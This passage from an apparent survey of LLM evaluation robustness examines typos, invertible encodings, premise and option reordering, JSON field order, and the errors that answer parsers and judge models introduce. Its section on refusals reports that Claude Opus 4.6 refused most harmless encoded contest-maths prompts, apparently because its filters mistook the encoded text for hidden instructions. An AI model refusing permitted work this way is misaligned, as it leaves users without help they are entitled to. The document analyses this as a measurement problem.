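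The released models differ from the test models in several ways, so we can't tell from the table whether size or training text made the difference. The table does show that a model with the same tokenizer can learn to read English typos, at least well enough to answer very easy questions.

### Typos in harder problems

The losses are larger when a question takes several steps to solve. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, repeating each test with three random seeds. They edited one letter in 10% of the words, replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard or swapping it with the letter beside it. For comparison, they added filler such as "um" or "you know", which lengthens the prompt but leaves its words intact.

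The table gives accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

| Model | Original | Filler | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5 | 84.0 | 70.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8 | 70.9 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.7 | 37.8 | 27.6 | 20.1 |

The same edits lowered scores by 5 to 12 points on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. A passage often repeats or implies the information a typo damages, whereas a mathematics problem usually states each quantity once.

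Some of the loss on GSM8K occurs because the edits also change numbers. As with QSTN's character swaps, turning 48 into 84 changes the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 problems that models had solved in their original form. When swapped letters or digits affected a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. Damaged words therefore cause errors too, but the figures in the table overstate the effect of edits that preserve meaning.

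In a more controlled test, the researchers took problems containing an irrelevant sentence and applied the same kind of damage either to that sentence or to the text needed for the answer. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points when the irrelevant sentence was damaged and by 21 points when the needed text was. So distraction alone doesn't explain the effect of typos.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the performance loss comes from fragmentation, the breaking of familiar tokens into unusual pieces. These pieces also draw attention away from useful parts of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the others. The harmless filler rules out length as the main cause, but the evidence for fragmentation is mixed.

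One experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 GSM8K problems, comparing typos with neutral padding that added the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 69.4% on the original problems, 66.2% with padding and 64.2% with keyboard slips. The last two differ by only ten problems. Swapped letters broke up the tokens as much as keyboard slips did, but accuracy with swapped letters was 68.2%, higher than with padding.

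A larger analysis of 4,160 answers found that fragmentation was the best predictor of failure among the measures tested. But it combined prompts in which 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words had typos. More typos produce more fragments and destroy more information, and the analysis didn't separate these effects.

Edits that imitate errors in scanned text caused the most fragmentation of any edit on Llama 3.3 70B, but accuracy on GSM8K was 91%, compared with 95% on the originals and 79% with swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues think that scanning errors produce pieces the model has often seen before. This is plausible, though it means that the amount of fragmentation alone doesn't predict the harm. The test had only 100 questions per benchmark.

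The drop also varied widely within the study. Keyboard slips in 10% of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points in the main test, 5 in the padding experiment and 38 in another experiment with 100 problems. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this spread. The experiments used different samples of questions, and their prompts may also have differed. Tran's warning about comparing results from separately written tests seems to apply even within a single paper.

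Correcting a prompt before the model answers it can replace a visible error with a hidden one. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard slips on BoolQ, but it made results worse for swapped letters because it sometimes chose a real but incorrect word. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected the prompts, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passages that the questions depended on. Spell-checkers also can't detect swapped digits, such as 84 in place of 48.

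The researchers also tried repairs inside the models, copying parts of the run on each clean prompt into the run on its damaged version for 100 GSM8K problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the clean embeddings recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and restoring both the embeddings and the attention pattern recovered 71%. Restoring only the attention pattern made the loss 41% larger, possibly because it directed the model to the right place in the prompt while the word there was still damaged. Restoring both also helped Mistral and Gemma but had no clear benefit for Qwen.

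### GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning

Zhu and colleagues also ran a small test on GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and with it set to high, using 100 questions from each benchmark. PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, and HellaSwag is the sentence-completion test. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy.

| Benchmark | Keyboard slips, no reasoning | Keyboard slips, high reasoning | Swapped letters, no reasoning | Swapped letters, high reasoning |
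|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −11 | −19 | −1 | −3 |
| PIQA | −16 | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| HellaSwag | −6 | −23 | +3 | −8 |
| GSM8K | −4 | −9 | −15 | −23 |
| Average | −9.3 | −14.7 | −5.0 | −8.7 |

Their data are too thin to support their conclusion that reasoning amplifies the damage, which they suggest may happen because an early misreading carries through more steps. Reasoning reduced the loss on PIQA with both edits, and HellaSwag accounts for most of the difference reasoning made with keyboard slips. Excluding HellaSwag, the average loss from keyboard slips was 10.3 points without reasoning and 12 with it. Romanou and colleagues' much larger test found that reasoning slightly reduced the harm from typos and similar edits on Claude Opus 4.5.

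The losses are harder to dismiss because accuracy fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 97% of the original GSM8K problems but only 82% with swapped letters, although some swaps may have changed the numbers in the problems.

### The Robust Reasoning Benchmark

Unlike a typo, which leaves most of a prompt readable, an encoding can make all of it unreadable until the model reverses the encoding. The Robust Reasoning Benchmark (2026) consists of 13 transformations of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. Each transformation is invertible, so someone who knows the rule can recover the original problem.

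| Transformations | What they do |
|---|---|
| Word, sentence and letter reversal (3) | Reverse the order of the words, the order of the sentences, or the letters within each word |
| Interleaving (3) | Mix the problem with a second one, alternating by word, by line or by single character |
| Opposites and wrappers (2) | Give terms new meanings, which a block of definitions in the prompt explains |
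| Snakes (2) | Write the text back and forth across a grid, in rows or in columns |
| Rail fence and rectangle (2) | Write the text in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle, filling the gaps with dots |
| "Not Not" (1) | Changes the wording in a way that needs no decoding |

The two snake layouts can produce very different text. The snake that runs along rows of three letters turns "planet" into "pla" above "ten", because the second row runs from right to left. The snake that runs along columns of three produces the rows "pt", "le" and "an".

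Except for "Not Not", each transformed prompt comes with a plain-English description of its rule and instructions to recover the original problem, solve it and put the final answer in a marked box. The researchers clean the text before encoding it so that grid columns and rectangle edges stay intact. In the rail-fence version, for example, the encoded message contains no line breaks of its own.

They tested eight models. The three closed models were GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The five open-weight models were Qwen3 30B, two Nemotron models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-120b. They collected eight answers per problem from each closed model and 16 from each open one, with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 32,000 tokens.

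The 2024 AIME had only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. The original problems came with only the usual instruction to reason step by step, so the measured drop includes any effect of the decoding instructions. Adding similar instructions to the unencoded problems would have helped control for that effect.

Two versions of the paper give somewhat different average drops in accuracy.

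| Model | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 42% |
| Open-weight model with the largest drop | 54% | 55% |

In both, GPT-5.4 and Gemini lost little, while Claude and the weakest open model lost about half. The detailed results below are for the 2024 problems.

### Decoding and solving

To answer correctly on this benchmark, a model must recover the problem and then solve it. A model that recovers 50% of the problems and solves 90% of those would score 45%, and so would one that recovers 90% and solves 50% of those. Distinguishing failures to recover a problem from failures to solve it requires scoring the recovered text separately. As with requested answer formats, the task has changed, so these results shouldn't be averaged with results for typos or extra spaces.

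This makes the lowest scores difficult to interpret. Qwen3 30B and the DeepSeek model scored 0% on rail fence problems and on problems interleaved character by character. The researchers see the open models' losses as a sign that their mathematical reasoning depends too much on standard text. But if a model never recovered the problem, its score doesn't show whether it could do the mathematics.

Gemini scored 98% with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical one, while Qwen3 fell from 16% to about 1%. The researchers attribute the difference to training on text that runs from left to right. Tokenization could also explain it. The horizontal snake keeps every other row in normal reading order, which preserves many whole words and their tokens, but the vertical snake breaks up nearly all of them.

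The token limit may also have contributed. On the rectangle, Nemotron 7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right. That average is close to the 32,000-token limit, so some of its responses probably ended before it reached an answer.

Long decoding might also make the mathematics itself harder. To study this, the researchers put several unencoded problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models did worse on that problem after working through the others, even though the scoring accepted a correct answer in any of the boxes and counted responses that hit the token limit as correct. A model's earlier work therefore seems to interfere with its later work. The experiment involved no decoding, so it is unclear how much this interference contributes to the losses on encoded problems.

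### Refusals counted as wrong answers

Claude's large drop came from refusals instead. It refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and the benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The researchers suspect that Claude's safety filters misclassified the encoded text as an attempt to pass hidden instructions, but they didn't test this explanation.

The prompts contained only contest mathematics, so refusing them protected nobody, and a refusal is still a failure for someone who wanted the answer. But Claude's average drop of 42% or 52%, though similar to that of a weak open model, is a poor measure of how well it can decode text or do mathematics.

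Excluding refusals wouldn't give a fair score either, because Claude refused some encodings far more often than others, and the remaining prompts would make up a different and possibly easier test. A better report would give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals for each transformation.

The paper covers no models newer than these, and all three companies have since released successors. The refusal rate is probably the result most likely to have changed, because a company can adjust its filters without changing how well the model reasons.

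## Changing the order of sentences, options and fields

Reordering moves whole sentences, options or fields but leaves each one readable, so the model has nothing to decode, unlike with the reversed text in the Robust Reasoning Benchmark. It preserves meaning only if no item's meaning depends on its position. "Ana is taller than Omar" and "Omar is taller than Carl" can change places, but steps that happen in sequence can't. If Ana has ten apples, gives away half and then buys four, she ends up with nine, but if she buys the four first, she ends up with seven.

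Pronouns cause the same trouble, since "She lives in Rome" can refer to Ana or Ruth depending on which sentence comes before it. The answer option "none of the above" has to stay last, and "both A and B" refers to other options by letter. A tester should keep such options in place or leave the question out.

A random shuffle may also change little. Three steps have six possible orders, so a third of random draws return either the original order or its reverse. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) avoids this by always using the order 3, 1, 2.

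### Premises in the order of the proof

Here is a problem with three premises in two orders. The answer to both versions is yes.

| Proof order | Reverse order |
|---|---|
| The alarm rings. | If the dog barks, the baby wakes. |
| If the alarm rings, the dog barks. | If the alarm rings, the dog barks. |
| If the dog barks, the baby wakes. | The alarm rings. |
| Does the baby wake? | Does the baby wake? |

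A reader can apply each rule on reaching it when the premises are in proof order, but when they are reversed, the reader has to get to the last premise before applying either rule and then work back up the list.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested this on longer problems written with nonsense words, such as "If fum, then wozz". They moved only the rules and always listed the facts afterward. They generated 200 problems for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules. Each problem had 15 versions, which combined five rule orders with 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules. Every conclusion was true, and the model had to write out a proof, which counted as correct only if every step was valid.

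They described each order by its Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of rules in proof order − pairs in reverse order)/all pairs.

Tau is 1 when the rules are in proof order and −1 when they are in reverse. For three rules in the order 2, 1, 3, two of the three pairs are in proof order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The table gives the percentage of valid proofs for problems with 12 rules and no irrelevant ones.

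| Tau | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proof order) | 96.5 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 82.0 | 65.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| −0.5 | 84.5 | 59.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| −1 (reverse) | 84.0 | 57.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best in proof order. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order got closer to the reverse, while GPT-4-turbo did worst with a partly shuffled list.

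The size of the drop depends heavily on the strict scoring. In reverse order, GPT-4-turbo never claimed that the conclusion was unprovable, and all its failures were proofs containing an invented fact or rule. Scoring only the final yes or no would probably have given it about 100% in both proof order and reverse order.

Chen and colleagues found that models tend to use the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule doesn't apply yet, they may make up the fact that rule needs. For PaLM 2-L, the share of proofs with invented facts rose from 8.5% when the rules were in proof order to 30% when they were reversed. Chen and colleagues ruled out the explanation that models overlook material in the middle of a prompt. Moving the whole block of relevant rules to the beginning, middle or end of the list changed PaLM 2-L's accuracy by at most 3.5 points, compared with about 20 points for changing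 the order within the block. The researchers suggest that the preference for the listed order comes from generating text left to right, or from the training text, but they didn't test either explanation.

### Reordered word problems

For R-GSM, the same researchers took grade-school mathematics problems of at least five sentences, kept the final question in place and rewrote the rest in another order. They dropped problems that had no other valid order and checked by hand that the answer stayed the same. This produced 220 pairs. The table's counts of broken and repaired items follow from the accuracies they report.

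| Model | Original | Reordered | Broken | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

These drops are probably larger than a random valid order would cause. To save work, the researchers had a program try different orders until one made a model fail, and they used that order if it preserved the answer.

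Some reordered problems are also harder for a person. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of what remains after getting home, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. The text mentions only afterwards that he lost ten bills on the way home. The answer is 240 bills, but a model that subtracts the ten bills last gets 290, and all four models failed. Overlooking the order of events was the most common error the researchers identified, so R-GSM partly tests how well a model works out that order.

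### Premise order on newer models

Shuffling had much less effect on accuracy in a recent test of a simpler task. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, descriptions of lines of 4 to 1,024 people, with sentences such as "James is in front of Andrew". They asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. They also sent the original prompt a second time, which many such tests don't do, and the rerun column shows the results. "Same answer" is the percentage of answers that matched the first run.

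| Second prompt | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 same answer | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.4 | 96.4 | 95.0 | 93.7 |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 91.1 |
| Every premise reworded, order kept | 84.1 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 |

Reshuffling changed about 3 to 4 more answers per 100 than a rerun did, and had little effect on accuracy. Rewording "James is in front of Andrew" as "Andrew is behind James" did far more harm.

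This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because both of Jiang and Zhai's orders were random and neither followed the proof. Their question also always concerns the two people at the ends of the line, so a model can answer it from a single sentence about either one, without following a chain.

In an earlier version of their test, the program listed the names at the start of each prompt in the same order as the line, so the list could reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with this list and 77.3% when the names were shuffled, although the premises alone were enough to solve the problem. A tester should therefore check the original prompt for lists whose order happens to match the solution.

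Reasoning before answering nearly removed the combined effect of reshuffling and rewording. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original prompts and 82.6% on the altered ones. With high reasoning effort it scored 99.9% and 99.4%.

Order still affects reasoning models on harder logic problems. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, gave four open models lists of either-or statements and asked whether all of them could be true together. Shuffling the statements changed accuracy significantly in all four families of problems. In one family, where many statements require two things to match or differ, shuffling improved accuracy. Based on the models' written reasoning, the researchers think that neighbouring statements had led the models to follow a false pattern, but they did not test this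 separately.

Reordering may also change fewer answers than other edits that preserve logic. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with changes derived from formal logic. Changes to the premises altered between 10.6% and 21.9% of answers, depending on the model, while renaming the terms or rephrasing the conclusion altered about a third on average. The premise changes included repeating, adding, merging and splitting premises as well as reordering them, so the rate for reordering alone could be higher or lower.

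The original order is not always the best. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the order of the premises reduced logical fallacies in most of the models. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% on one type of inference but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score. Averaging over models could hide both changes.

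A model can answer well while still representing order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models the same problems in 50 orders and compared each model's internal representations before it answered. The more accurate models tended to represent the orders more distinctly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. The weakest correlation was no longer significant after Tao controlled for model size, and a correlation can't show that tracking order improves accuracy.

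### Answer options and cyclic orders

In the next question, the correct answer moves from A to D.

| Letter | Original | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? | Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? |
| A | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen |
| B | Oxygen | Nitrogen |
| C | Nitrogen | Helium |
| D | Helium | Carbon dioxide |

When the options are reordered, the answer key has to be updated to match, or the scorer will mark a correct D as wrong. If the model answers A both times, its answer has changed from carbon dioxide to oxygen even though the letter is the same. Testers should therefore compare the text of the chosen options.

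Two papers from 2023 showed that option order affects models' answers. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found performance gaps of roughly 13% to 75% between the most and least favorable orders, depending on the model and benchmark. They suggest that order decides the answer mainly when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options. Chujie Zheng and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks and traced most of the bias to the option letters, with models favoring a token such as "A" regardless of the option's content. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so these effect sizes are historical.

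Testing every order of four options takes 24 runs per question. A cyclic test takes only four, moving the last option to the front after each run so that every option appears once in every position. The table shows three imaginary models. The first always picks the correct answer, the second always picks A, and the third picks whichever of carbon dioxide and oxygen comes first.

| Order of options, A to D | Knows the answer | Always picks A | Picks the earlier of two |
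|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen, helium | Right | Right | Right |
| Helium, carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Nitrogen, helium, carbon dioxide, oxygen | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Oxygen, nitrogen, helium, carbon dioxide | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Score | 100% | 25% | 75% |

All three models answer the original question correctly. The cyclic test lowers the second model's score to the 25% expected from guessing, but the third model still scores 75% when it should score 50%. Rotation puts each option in every position equally often, but carbon dioxide still comes before oxygen in three of the four orders. Also running the four rotations of the reversed list, which makes eight runs in total, corrects this.

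The second model's habit could be a preference for the letter A or for the first position. To tell them apart, a tester can keep the options in place and label them D, C, B, A from top to bottom. A model that prefers the letter will choose the bottom option, and one that prefers the first position will still choose the top one.

When a model's probabilities are available, the two orders can also give an estimate of how strong a letter preference is. Zheng's team assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the preference for that letter times the belief in the option beside it. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the right one odds of 4 to 1 when it is A and 1 to 1 when it is B. Then

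preference × belief = 4 and belief/preference = 1,

so both are 2. The model believes in the right option by 2 to 1 and prefers the letter A by 2 to 1. The calculation works only if the preference is the same in both orders.

Preferences for particular answers haven't disappeared. When Jiang and Zhai used "left" and "right" in place of "in front" and "behind", GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78% of the original prompts, although the correct answer was yes for exactly half. Such a preference also makes a model look consistent. If a model says yes with probability q whatever the question, two of its answers will agree with probability

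q² + (1 − q)².

When q is 0.85, the expected agreement without any knowledge is 74.5%. Jiang and Zhai therefore subtract it and rescale the rest, so that 0 means no more agreement than the bias predicts and 1 means complete agreement.

### Worked examples and batches of items

The order of the worked examples in a prompt shouldn't affect the answer either. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that in text classification, the same examples could give nearly state-of-the-art accuracy in one order and chance accuracy in another. An order that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another.

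*Order Matters* (2025) shows smaller effects on newer open models and harder tasks. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 65.8% across orders and scored 69.6% with the best one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 68.3% and scored 73.7% with its best order. Part of each gap is luck, since choosing the order using separate practice questions reduced the gain from 3.8 to 1.1 points for Llama, but only from 5.4 to 4.4 for the distilled model.

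Order matters much more when a model has to process many items in one prompt. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) arranges items so that those with the most common label come first, in the middle or last. Every model had a gap of at least 40 points between its best and worst arrangements, and Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick had gaps of around 90. Models generally did best with the most common label first, and often fell below chance with it in the middle. These arrangements are extreme, so the gaps are a poor guide to the effect of a random shuffle, but they are a good reason not to sort a batch by label or date before sending it.

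### Fields in a JSON Schema

Programs often require a model to reply in JSON and describe the permitted fields in a JSON Schema. The order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning, so a schema that lists `reasoning` and then `answer` accepts the same documents as one that lists them in reverse. A program can check a reordered schema by testing the same sample documents against both versions.

The order can still affect how the model produces the document. Many constrained decoders make the model write fields in the order the schema lists them. For the alarm problem, the two schemas would then lead to these outputs:

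- `{"reasoning": "The alarm rings, so the dog barks, so the baby wakes.", "answer": "yes"}`
- `{"answer": "yes", "reasoning": "The alarm rings, so the dog barks, so the baby wakes."}`

In the second, the model answers "yes" before it has written any reasoning, so the reasoning can only justify that answer. A model that reasons privately before it starts the JSON might lose much less accuracy.

Tran includes this edit in perturber's catalog, along with edits that reorder a field's permitted values or the alternative forms a value may take. Tran proposes the mechanisms but doesn't measure their effect on any model. The closest measured result comes from ordinary prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that asking for the conclusion first removed the benefit of a prompt designed to structure the model's reasoning. This supports the explanation for field order,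 although the test covered a single puzzle and didn't reorder a schema.

Tran's explanation for reordered values is less convincing. Tran writes that the decoder explores the permitted values in order and so may favor an early one. But a decoder that only blocks invalid tokens allows every permitted value at once, whatever their order in the schema. If the schema also appears in the prompt, the model reads the values as a list, and any effect could come from the same position bias as with answer options.

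A tester can separate these two routes by changing the order first in only the schema text that the model reads, and then in only the decoder's copy.

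## Score drops caused by the answer parser

A transformation can lower a score without making the model's answers worse if it changes how the model writes them. In the example below, the question is which planet is closest to the Sun, and the options are Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth. The transformation replaces the option letters with numbers. The answer parser looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and the correct letter is B.

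| Option labels | Response | What the parser finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | Answer: B | B | Right |
| 1 to 4 | (2) | Nothing | Wrong |
| 1 to 4 | Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun. | Nothing | Wrong |

All three responses are correct, but either of the last two would go into the outcome matrix as a broken item. Changing the rule to expect "Answer: 2" wouldn't help, because neither contains that text. If this happened on 20 of 100 questions, the delta would be −20 points even though the model's answers to those questions were still correct.

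A scorer distorts the delta much less if it misses the same share of right answers in both versions. If a model is right 80% of the time with or without the edit, and the scorer accepts 90% of right answers, both scores are 72% and the delta is correctly zero. But if the edit makes the model's phrasing less predictable, so that the scorer accepts only 75% of right answers, the second score is 60% and the delta is −12 points.

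### Extraction and matching

Exact matching compares the whole response with the expected answer, so it rejects "B." when the expected answer is "B". More often, testers ask the model to end its response in a fixed format, then use a regular expression (a pattern describing the text to look for) to extract the answer before comparing it. This can fail if the model doesn't follow the format or the expression doesn't extract the answer correctly.

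In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of failure separately for 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They then compared the marks given by regular expressions with those given by a large judge model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 labels.

In one extraction failure, a small Llama model correctly explained what the abbreviation "ISA" stood for but never wrote "Final answer". In a matching failure, Falcon-3 7B ended its response to a geometry problem with "Final answer:" and the correct number, 45, in a LaTeX box. The scorer didn't match the boxed number to the plain 45 in the key.

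The table gives the percentage points of accuracy that some models lost at each step.

| Model and type of task | Lost in extraction | Lost in matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, multiple choice | 0.1 | Gained 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, questions about a passage | 0.0 | 28.7 |

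On multiple choice, the same rule barely lowered Gemma's score, but Qwen lost nearly a quarter of the marks and fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. Counting unreadable responses would not have revealed the problem, since nearly all of Qwen's responses were readable. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a small model to mark answers. Using it only on unreadable multiple-choice responses raised agreement with the judge's labels from 88.8% to 90.5%, while using it on every response raised agreement to 97.7%.

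Researchers also disagree about what to do when the parser finds no answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) counts such responses, 1.5% of 345,600, as wrong. *ABCD* (2026) uses a program that picks an answer at random. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them from the accuracy calculation. It argues that they reflect real problems with the models, such as contradictory answers or endless repetition, but that seems a better reason to count them as wrong than to exclude them.

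The choice of how to score unreadable responses can affect accuracy more than the transformation does. For example, a model might answer 100 four-option questions with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 that the parser can't read. Its accuracy is 60% if the unreadable responses count as wrong, about 65% if random guesses replace them, and 75% if they are excluded.

A looser pattern matches more responses but may extract the wrong text. If it accepts any number, it can pick one from the middle of the working, although *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) checked its items by hand and found no such errors. Parsers can also misread number formats. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available parser that treats every period as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German response of "2.000", meaning two thousand, would become 2.

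### Option probabilities

Log-likelihood scoring, which Tran used on ARC-Challenge, avoids extraction by comparing the probabilities of the options, or just of their letters, as continuations of the prompt. But the most probable option may not be the answer the model would write. A model about to write "The correct answer is B" gives most of its probability to "The" and may give A more of the small remainder than B.

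*Look at the Text* (2024) compares scoring by first-token probability with scoring by written answer on MMLU. Gemma 7B scored 30.2% by the first method and 50.8% by the second, while Mistral 7B scored about 53% by both. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 models on MMLU and found an average accuracy of 39.9% with option probabilities and 62.0% when the models could reason before answering. Reasoning explains little of this gap, because models told to write only the final answer still scored 59.4%.

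Option probabilities also exaggerate some effects of format. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token scores were more sensitive to prompt format than written answers were, and more biased toward particular options. Some of the answer changes Tran found might therefore not have appeared in written answers.

Many closed models don't supply the probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) lists Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash among them. A study that covers open and closed models may therefore have to use a different scorer for each type, as Sclar and colleagues did.

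### Symbolic checks

For mathematics, a symbolic checker converts the model's answer and the reference answer into expressions and tests whether they are equal, so it accepts 1/2 for 0.5. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the most difficult dataset.

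The checkers can miss equivalents that depend on context, such as 90° for 0.5π or "180 minutes" for "3 hours". They can also reject correct answers over trivial differences. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example in which the only difference is that the key has +∞ and the model's answer has ∞.

Huang and colleagues found that the checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A checker that works well on one model therefore needs testing again on its successor. Error rates can be much higher outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Some of the rejected responses gave the text of an option instead of its letter.

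### Judge models

A judge model reads the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the two answers match. It can accept both "(2)" and "Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun." However, it often makes the mistake of accepting wrong answers. The judge in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* accepted too many wrong multiple-choice answers, so the researchers went back to exact matching for those questions. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) shows the model o3 giving credit for a set of solutions that was only partly right.

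Judges are also language models, so the wording of their instructions can affect their verdicts. According to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), minor changes to a judge's prompt can shift its agreement with the reference labels by 1 to 5 points. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini reached the same majority verdict under two equivalent prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 7 of 10. Those judges had to choose the better of two responses. That task and deciding whether a response to a harmful request is itself harmful are both harder than checking a response against a known answer.

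Huang and colleagues found that judges that write out their reasoning were easily fooled by responses containing empty characters or garbled text. This matters especially for character edits, because a model may copy odd characters from the prompt into its response.

Combining a judge with a program can reduce these errors. Huang and colleagues used a judge only for answers that the symbolic checker had rejected. This recognized about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. Alternatively, a model can extract the answer and leave the marking to a later step. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked 100 such extractions and found one clear error and one doubtful case.

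### Twelve templates and two kinds of scorer

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity comes from the scorer. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested reply format. The changes were milder on the other benchmarks. On MATH, for example, the templates differed only in the headings around the problem and in the worked examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models under test, was also the judge.

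The table gives the average correlation between the model rankings from each pair of templates. SimpleQA had no conventional scorer.

| Benchmark | Conventional scorer | Correlation with that scorer | With the judge, same models | With the judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Option probabilities | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | Option probabilities | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
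| GPQA Diamond | Option probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| MATH | Symbolic check | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | None | None | None | 0.81 |

The largest difference was for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. With option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 with the judge. The accuracy of two older models also varied much less with the judge, which suggests that the improvement isn't limited to newer models. On MATH, the symbolic check was as stable as the judge, so a conventional scorer can be good enough.

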